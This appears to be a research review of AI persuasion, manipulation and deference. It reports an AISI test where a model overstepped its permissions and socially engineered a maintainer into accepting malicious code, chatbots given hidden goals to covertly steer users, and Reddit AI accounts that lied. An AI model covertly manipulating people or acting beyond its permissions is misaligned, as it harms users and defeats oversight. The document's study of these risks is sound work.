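Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied petition signing. They recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments and assigned each response to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. An AI model spent an average of seven minutes trying to persuade the participant to sign. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

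Signing took some effort, because participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and press the button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used a different set of persuasion strategies.

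AISI included this work in a summary of two years of its research, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which draws on studies with over 80,000 participants. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports from the summary that signing rose from about 21% to about 40%, which matches the second experiment. "Nearly doubled" is accurate for that experiment, but the effect in the first was about a third smaller.

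Success at changing attitudes did not predict success at getting signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques worked best for signatures, at 23.7 points, followed by asking people to plan exactly how they would act, at 21.2.

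Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing people's minds and mobilising them are separate processes. In their data, the AI changed attitudes mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Someone who has favoured nuclear disarmament for twenty years does not need to be persuaded of it, but may never have been asked to sign a petition.

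The lack of correlation is only weak evidence that effects on ratings and effects on behaviour are unrelated. With only 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate link could easily exist. The eight strategies also differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, which leaves little variation to predict. Still, the result means that a developer should not assume that a ranking of its models by their effect on ratings also holds for behaviour.

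### Eight weeks of covert argument

Unlike ordinary chatbot users, the people in all these experiments were paid to complete a conversation on a chosen subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot can try to persuade users only when an opportunity arises.

They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and other features of a commercial product, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the service for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three arms for eight weeks:

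- **Stealth (1,422 people).** The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular unconditional payment to everyone.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Single conversation (632 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction either, but at the end of the eight weeks, these people had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI with a chatbot inside a survey.

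The hidden instruction let the chatbot raise UBI at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the discussion had already turned to a topic like jobs, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans hold firm views on it and because it fits into many everyday subjects. The study paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more openings than it would usually get.

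Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points.

Velez and colleagues also treated one question, on a UBI of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary referendum. On that measure the covert chatbot moved 1% of votes and the open conversation moved 21%. The researchers counted neutral answers as votes against, and most participants started out in favour of UBI, so the 21% includes supporters who only softened to "neutral" as well as people who changed sides.

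### Weak persuasion or low exposure

The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page in all three arms. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never saw UBI mentioned in eight weeks.

The 0.034 is an average over everyone in the stealth group, including people who never heard the chatbot argue its side. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers divided the average by the increase in the share of people who heard the argument. Assignment to the stealth group raised that share by 51 percentage points, and 0.034 ÷ 0.51 is about 0.07 (the paper gives 0.068, from unrounded figures). The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone who never heard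 the argument.

This figure is about a fifth of what it should be if low exposure were the whole explanation, which is close to 0.36. People who never heard the argument therefore account for a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap between the covert chatbot and the open conversation, leaving a factor of five unexplained.

Most of the rest probably comes from how little the chatbot said about UBI. In covert conversations where it raised the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is a much weaker argument than a conversation devoted to UBI. Timing also matters, because participants in the open conversation gave their ratings straight afterwards, whereas someone in the stealth arm may have read the remark weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to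 raise UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers could not randomise who talked about money that day.

Repeating the remark did not seem to make it more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for it had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, and their views did not change more. But even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations, so the experiment provides little evidence about a chatbot that brings up a subject every day.

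During the first four weeks, the researchers also ran a smaller test in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Since the instruction was hidden in this test too, secrecy does not explain why the persuasion was weak. The results suggest that a slanted chatbot can influence people who have come to talk about the subject, but is less effective when they have come to talk about something else.

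A company that wanted a larger effect could have its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue for longer, but users might notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent to covert persuasion. The deterrent looks fairly weak, though, because people in the stealth arm trusted the service as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

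### How long effects last

Most of the effect of a conversation with an AI disappears within months. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again. Faisal reports that the average immediate effect in AISI's earlier experiment with 42,300 people was 9.4 points.

| Conversation | Time since | Share of the immediate effect left |
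|---|---|---|
| Chatbot favourable to social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| AI on political issues (AISI, 2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI on policy proposals (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Humans on the same proposals (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 5% |

These rows do not form a single curve, because the subjects, models and participants differ. In the last two rows, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The remaining 1.9 points are a small effect, but they are some evidence that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep doing that for ten months.

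Some changes in belief may last. Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

The donation effect did not last. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave away. A fading effect matters less for a single action than for a belief, because the first donation and the petition signature still count. Similarly, a voter whom a chatbot persuades the night before an election only has to stay persuaded until the polls close. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the 0.36 effect of their open conversation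 would have lasted.

### Whether study results predict real influence

Researchers broadly agree that AI is persuasive in experiments but disagree about how much this matters outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is the "easy" part and getting their attention is the hard part. The field experiment supports this, and so do data on chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of one week in September 2026, in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

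Campaigns also have to pay to reach people. Simon reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this expense included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional campaigning. Generating the text with a model costs almost nothing, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half. A campaign would welcome that saving, but it is far from enough to revolutionize politics.

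Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, the effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. This is a good argument against very large effects, since opinion polls would show it if chatbots were routinely moving a fifth of voters, but it cannot rule out small ones because an election has no control group. Even in a controlled survey of 2,566 people, Velez and colleagues' estimate for the imaginary referendum ranged from −1.6 to 3.7 points. A covert shift of one point could decide a close election without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

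In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) finds that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it is still an open question whether those campaigns change public opinion.

Linch takes a middle position, placing current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense that includes building relationships and shaping what large groups believe. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, which is reasonable for mass persuasion but relies on an overall impression that nobody has measured. The best counterexample, which Linch also describes, is an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile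 of users at changing opinions, and nobody was paid for their attention. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. But everyone who posts on that forum has asked for an argument, so the experiment avoided the obstacle that Simon considers decisive.

AISI's researchers make more modest claims than some headlines about their work. In both of their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such long, attentive conversations may be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. According to Faisal, AISI accepts that its trials do not show how often AI influences people in daily life. The trials do show what happens once a person is paying attention, which nobody could learn by watching elections.

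Many of the harms that worry the AI Security Institute (AISI) don't require a mass audience either. Its examples are state-linked workers who use AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and extremist groups that use it for recruitment. AISI also describes an incident in its own testing in the summer of 2026, when a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it had permission to do and used social engineering (tricking people instead of machines) to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) likewise treats influence over people as a key capability in many of the earliest routes by which AI could take control from humans. Low exposure protected most of the voters in the field experiment, but it protects recruiters and maintainers much less because they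 read and answer messages as part of their jobs.

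## Counting manipulative tactics and testing whether they work

A trial can show that a chatbot changed people's minds without showing how. To find out how, researchers search the transcripts for manipulative tactics, and the rate at which these appear is the usual measure of a model's propensity to manipulate. Counting tactics is much cheaper than running a trial, but it may be a poor substitute, because the evidence so far mostly suggests that the models that use these tactics most are not the ones that influence people most.

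### How researchers count tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* counts eight tactics, which Google DeepMind's researchers selected with help from experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples in this table are invented and again involve the person with £5,000 to invest.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | "Without these shares, you'll spend your old age in poverty." |
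| Appeal to guilt | "Your children will pay for your caution." |
| Othering and maligning | "Only crooked bankers recommend index funds." |
| Doubt in one's environment | "You can't believe anything the financial press prints." |
| Doubt in one's own perception | "You've always been bad at judging risk." |
| False promises | "You'll double your money by Christmas." |
| Pressure to conform | "Everyone your age is buying." |
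| False urgency or scarcity | "The offer closes tonight." |

The overall rate is the share of the model's responses that contain at least one tactic. A response with one mild appeal to guilt counts the same as a response that combines five tactics.

An LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's text, does the labelling after seeing a few labelled examples. The researchers checked the judge on clear examples that between two and five outside experts had labelled. It was right 94.8% of the time and found 93.8% of the responses that contained a tactic.

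The updated judge did far worse on difficult examples, agreeing with human labels only 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. For each tactic, the researchers had collected up to 100 responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and two people labelled each one.

Experts then labelled a small number of the difficult examples. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's labels reflect a more stable idea of manipulation than the laypeople's do. But 0.15 is very weak agreement, and it seems more likely that difficult cases have no settled answer to check a judge against.

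The difficult examples all came from responses that a judge had flagged, so they are also of little use for studying manipulation that the judge overlooks. The judge would also miss the payment behind the running shoes, as would any reader of a transcript. The eight tactics don't include flattery or invented statistics, so a chatbot could use both constantly and still score zero.

### The trial of Gemini 3 Pro

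Google DeepMind's experiments had 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. They covered three domains.

- **Public policy.** Participants rated their support for a policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** Participants divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small bonus in their chosen strategy.
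- **Health.** Participants chose between two food supplements, one more effective and one with fewer risks. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

About a third of participants read one-sided information cards. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into the risky fund. For half of these people, the researchers also instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

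The researchers measured belief change differently depending on where a person started. A person who started neutral or already leaning the AI's way counted as "strengthened" after moving at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. A person who started on the other side counted as "changed sides" after crossing the midpoint. The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts because they are easier to read than the odds ratios it reports. Bold marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

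| Outcome | Cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | **55%** | **56%** |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | **46%** | **49%** |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | **39%** | **40%** |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | **42%** | **49%** |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | **62%** | **65%** |
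| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | **60%** | **62%** |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | **50%** | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | **55%** |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effects on beliefs in finance and its smallest in health. In health, the AI given only a goal strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did (50% compared with 58%, an odds ratio of 0.73).

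Much of the difference between domains comes from the cards. The AI told to manipulate strengthened 49% of preferences in finance, 56% of views in policy and 59% of preferences in health, the reverse of the order of its effects. The finance cards were much weaker than the health cards. The researchers suggest that people found the health cards more convincing because they were written as reviews from a focus group, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' opinions.

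When given only a goal, the chatbot also scored lower for being knowledgeable in health (2.8 out of 5) than in policy (4.3), and participants found it more repetitive on health. The researchers think Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick too closely to the information in its instructions.

Effects on behaviour were smaller, and only petition signing and investing the bonus differed significantly between the AI and the cards. The investment result is ambiguous because, as the paper describes the task, participants put the bonus into whatever strategy they had settled on, even if the AI had argued against it. The AI may therefore have made people more confident in their own choice rather than more willing to follow its advice.

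Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign, donate, ask for advice or pay. Results from one country therefore may not hold in another. These differences don't show that the AI was more or less manipulative in India, because the comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, and because the policies and funds differed between countries.

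### More tactics without more persuasion

The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, because they had tested the judge only on that subject. Gemini 3 Pro used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its responses when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common tactics.

The 8.8% rate suggests that a model may manipulate people simply because it has a goal to reach. But when the rate is this low, the judge's mistakes could account for much of it. The judge's scores on the clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.6% of harmless responses. If it made mistakes at the same rate here, about half of the responses counted in the 8.8% would be false alarms, compared with about a tenth of those in the 30.3%.

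The researchers also had the model talk to simulated participants, and its rates of manipulative tactics were more than twice as high as with real ones, at 64.5% when told to manipulate and 22.3% when given only a hidden goal. The rate was 1.9% when the model was told only to help the simulated person decide, so the hidden goal seems to matter a great deal. But simulated users are a poor guide to how often real users would encounter manipulation.

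The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics over three times as often as the other version, but it was not significantly better on any of the four policy outcomes. In finance it strengthened more preferences, and in health it did better on both measures of belief. Without a count of tactics in those two domains, we can't tell whether the tactics caused these differences.

Some tactics may backfire. In policy conversations, people were less likely to move in the AI's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it used maligning or tried to make them doubt their environment. These correlations don't establish cause. A model may use guilt only after the person has resisted everything else, in which case guilt would look ineffective even if it helped a little. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so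 some may be due to chance.

### How Google used the results

The first results from these methods appeared in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), before the full study. Google DeepMind publishes full evaluation results in such safety reports and summarises them in model cards, which describe each model.

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and several universities, dispute how Google interpreted the results. By their account of the safety report, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to manipulate than earlier models but "did not see evidence that this increase translates into greater manipulative efficacy". They point out that the average odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference was not statistically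 significant, but some of the error bars covered almost the whole chart.

Kowal and colleagues conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is probably more effective as well as more willing. They are right that such an imprecise test could easily miss a large increase, and a reader could mistake Google's wording for reassurance. But the error bars are also consistent with no increase. The later study of 10,101 people does not settle the question because it tested only Gemini 3 Pro.

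### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Two other experiments examined chatbots that secretly work against the person asking for advice. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) introduced PUPPET, a classification of manipulation by chatbots, and tested it with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, on a subject such as money, health or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

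Some of the chatbots had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making users emotionally dependent on AI or steering them towards sponsored products. Others had a prosocial one, such as encouraging users to seek support from friends. A control group talked to a chatbot with no hidden incentive.

Harmful incentives moved beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction. Prosocial incentives moved them 0.4 to 2.8 points in the wrong direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Beliefs in the control group moved by 1.4 points on average. Giving the chatbot a profile of the user made little difference. Under harmful incentives, beliefs moved 10.4 points with the profile and 9.7 points without it.

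As Shen and colleagues point out, most people already agree that friends are a good source of support, so a chatbot arguing for this has little room to raise their rating. The result therefore doesn't show that chatbots are naturally better at doing harm.

They then ran several existing tools for detecting manipulation on all 1,035 conversations and compared the labels with how far each person's belief had moved. The correlations were almost zero: −0.022 for a detector of mental manipulation, −0.023 for a check for unethical persuasion strategies, and 0.039 for a third tool. With this many conversations, a sizeable correlation would have shown up. A rating from 1 to 5 of how persuasive the chatbot was had a higher correlation, but still only 0.137.

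These results are stronger evidence against these particular detectors than against counting tactics in general. The mental manipulation detector came from work on film dialogue and the third tool from work on courtroom transcripts, so they may have labelled chatbot advice badly. A person's rating also varies for reasons unrelated to the conversation, which would weaken the correlation even for a perfect detector.

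Predicting the change directly worked better. Shen and colleagues gave four language models each transcript and the person's starting rating, and asked for the final rating. The predicted changes correlated moderately with the real ones (0.38 to 0.46, depending on the model), but the best model's typical error was 20 points. Guessing the average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate, since the real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points.

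The comparison with the detectors is also uneven, because the predicting models were given each person's starting rating. A rating that starts at 5 can hardly go down, so a model could predict some of the change without using the conversation. A fair test would measure how much adding the transcript improves a prediction based on the starting rating alone.

### A hidden aim with and without listed tactics

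*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving a chatbot a list of manipulative tactics made it more effective. The 233 participants considered imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

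One version was neutral, another had a hidden aim of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of established manipulation strategies. This table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Chatbot | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% or 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% or 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and listed tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

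The paper's abstract and results section give different values for two of the financial figures, so the table includes both. Both sets of figures show that the hidden aim greatly increased harmful choices and that adding the list of tactics did not increase them further. In financial decisions, the list also seemed to make the chatbot's hidden motive easier to notice. Without being asked, 28.9% of people who talked to the chatbot with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the one without it.

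The experiment shows that GPT-4o did not need a list of manipulative tactics to cause harm, which is worrying, but it does not show that tactics are irrelevant. The chatbot without the list was still awarded points for steering people towards harmful options and told to consider weaknesses associated with their personalities before choosing a strategy. It may well have used many of the listed tactics anyway, so Sabour and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm.

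The chatbot with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. "Pleasure induction", or making the person feel good, accounted for 29.8% of its responses on financial decisions and 45.8% on emotional ones. Guilt trips never exceeded about 5%. A judge looking for Google DeepMind's eight tactics would therefore probably have missed much of what this chatbot did.

### Willingness to persuade on request

Some evaluations measure only whether a model will try to persuade someone when told to. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known example, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). APE prompts a model to convince a simulated user, who starts out disagreeing, of one of 600 statements, which range from harmless opinions to encouragement to commit violence. An LLM judge labels each of the model's messages as an attempt or not, and a separate tool identifies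 refusals.

A persuasion attempt is any content apparently meant to shape someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, "regardless of the attempt's success". Such attempts are easier to label than manipulation. The judge's labels matched the majority label from three human labellers 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The judge could not grade the strength of a persuasion attempt. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at a randomly chosen intensity from 1 to 100, then asked the judge to identify the intensity. It was right about 2% of the time and repeatedly chose certain numbers, such as 85. APE therefore records only whether the model tried to persuade.

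The results showed a gap in developers' safeguards. On 100 clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user 59 times, although it refused every request to help directly with the same acts. When Kowal and colleagues repeated the evaluation in early 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade the user, but Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Gemini's rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when it was set to reason for longer before replying.

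Willingness to persuade is different from both propensity and efficacy. A model that gives honest reasons for preferring cake to pie has tried to persuade, but it has not manipulated anyone. A model could also refuse every harmful request in APE and still use a guilt trip in ordinary investment advice. Gemini 3 Pro's results show how much the three measures can differ. It complied with almost every harmful request in APE, but used manipulative tactics in only 8.8% of its policy responses when given only a goal. Under the same instructions, its effect on how much people strengthened their preferences ranged from 25 percentage points above the cards in finance to 8 points below them in health.

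### Whether failed attempts matter

Counting tactics is a bad substitute for running a trial because much of an AI's influence may come from things the count leaves out. A chatbot with a hidden aim can choose which facts to mention and which to omit without writing a sentence that a judge would flag. It can also persuade people by giving them a lot of information, as Hackenburg and colleagues' debating experiments suggest. A developer who trained a model to avoid fear and guilt would get a lower count, but the model might influence people just as much as before, or more if those tactics do backfire.

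Kowal and colleagues reply that an attempt matters even when it fails, because the same message could work on someone more vulnerable. The risk also grows with the number of people reached. A terrorist group's recruitment message that failed with 9,999 out of 10,000 readers would still gain one recruit, and a model can write such messages for very little money. On the most dangerous subjects, researchers can ethically measure only attempts.

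This reply is convincing for extreme topics. A developer doesn't need to know how often an argument for mass murder succeeds before stopping a model from making it. The reply is much less convincing for everyday advice about money or health, where trying to change someone's mind is often legitimate and a low-stakes trial is possible. For such advice, a high count of manipulative tactics is a good reason to run a trial, but skipping the trial isn't justified just because the count is low.

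## Deference on questions with a right answer

Wrong advice can do harm if people follow it, even without any manipulation. Deference is easiest to measure on questions with a right answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, because researchers can count separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice.

### Trust, agreement and deference

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "The AI can be trusted to provide reliable support." Deference is something people do, and it can occur without trust. Schemmer and colleagues note that someone may distrust a bank's adviser but decide that the advice is still the best option, or trust the adviser but reject a particular recommendation.

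People's trust scores predict how often they follow an AI's advice only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between the two, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. People who based their decisions on the AI's explanations tended to trust it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less.

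Agreement with an AI is also a poor measure of deference. The simplest behavioural measure is the follow rate, which many papers call the "agreement fraction". It is the share of decisions in which the person ends up with the option the AI favoured. Suppose a user who never sees the AI's advice is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 90%. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of questions and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the user and the AI agree 66% of the time without any deference.

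A user who is right 90% of the time would agree with the same AI on 82% of questions, again without being influenced by it. Experts could therefore have a higher follow rate than beginners without deferring more. People and AI systems also tend to find some of the same questions hard, which raises agreement further. To detect deference, researchers need to know what people would have answered without the advice.

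### The two-step design

To find out, researchers usually have the person answer a question before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Psychologists call this a *judge-advisor system*, and they used it to study human advice long before chatbots existed. It lets researchers calculate the *switch fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. The user in the example would initially disagree with the AI on 34% of questions, and only those would count toward the switch fraction.

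*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of the two-step design. People may stick to their first answer because they have already committed to it, and many real decisions don't include an independent first answer. Few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot. The design may therefore underestimate deference in ordinary use. The alternative is to show the advice along with the question and compare the answers with those of a control group that gets no advice. This is more realistic, but it measures only the average effect of advice and can't identify the questions on which a particular person changed their mind.

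### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. The standard measure is *weight of advice* (WOA):

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A WOA of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. A participant who moved from 143 pounds to 151 would have a WOA of 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4.

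All participants saw the same estimate, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged other people's guesses. The average WOA was 0.45 among participants told that the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told that it came from people.

A person who gets advice from one randomly chosen peer should generally average the peer's estimate with their own, giving a WOA of 0.5. Logg and colleagues report that people usually move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice and lose accuracy as a result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how to use WOA to calculate how precise people think the advice is relative to their own estimate. If people weight the two estimates in proportion to their perceived precision, this ratio is WOA ÷ (1 − WOA). In the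 photograph experiment, people treated advice from the "algorithm" as about 0.8 times as precise as their own estimates, and advice from "people" as about 0.4 times as precise. The advice was only one pound off the true weight, so most of them would have been more accurate if they had adopted it.

The formula breaks down in several situations. In these invented examples, the advice is always 163 pounds.

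| First estimate | Final estimate | WOA | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 138 | −0.25 | The person moved away from the advice |
| 143 | 173 | 1.5 | The person moved past the advice |
| 162 | 165 | 3 | The person moved only 3 pounds, but the advice was 1 pound away |
| 163 | Any | Undefined | The person already agreed, so the formula divides by zero |

Logg and colleagues changed values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which is common practice. This keeps one extreme value from distorting the average, but it also treats someone who moves away from the advice the same as someone who ignores it.

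The average can also misrepresent how people behave. An average WOA of 0.45 could mean that people compromise, or that 45% of them adopt the advice completely and the rest ignore it. Himmelstein (2022) therefore models the process in two stages. People first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then choose how far to move. In Himmelstein's analysis, the preference for algorithms came from the quick initial decision rather than from how people averaged the estimates. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) extends this approach to a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments.

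A high WOA can be appropriate, since good advice deserves a lot of weight. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) notes that WOA also requires numerical answers. For questions with a few fixed options, researchers count right and wrong answers instead.

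### Eight possible outcomes

In the two-step design, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table shows them for an invented user who answers 100 yes-or-no questions. The user's first answer is right on 70 and the AI's advice is right on 90, as in the earlier example. The names in the table follow Schemmer and colleagues.

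| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Name | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | None | 63 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | None | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | None | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | 3 |

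Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four combinations in which the AI confirms the person's first answer. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves, and if they change it, they have relied on neither.

The other four combinations give two main measures. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. For this user:

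- RAIR = 18 ÷ (18 + 9) = 67%
- Under-reliance rate = 9 ÷ (18 + 9) = 33%
- RSR = 3 ÷ (3 + 4) = 43%
- Over-reliance rate = 4 ÷ (3 + 4) = 57%

Perfectly appropriate reliance would mean an RAIR and an RSR of 100%. Because that is almost impossible, Schemmer and colleagues set a lower standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the person with the AI is more accurate than either would be alone. This user doesn't meet the lower standard, because their accuracy with the AI is 84%, which is above their 70% alone but below the AI's 90%.

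Leaving out cases where the AI confirms a user's answer makes RAIR and RSR cleaner measures, but it also hides one way an AI can do harm. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people scrutinized an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. A user who is already wrong may stop checking once an AI confirms their answer, and neither measure would count the mistake.

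### Why one number is not enough

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
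|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
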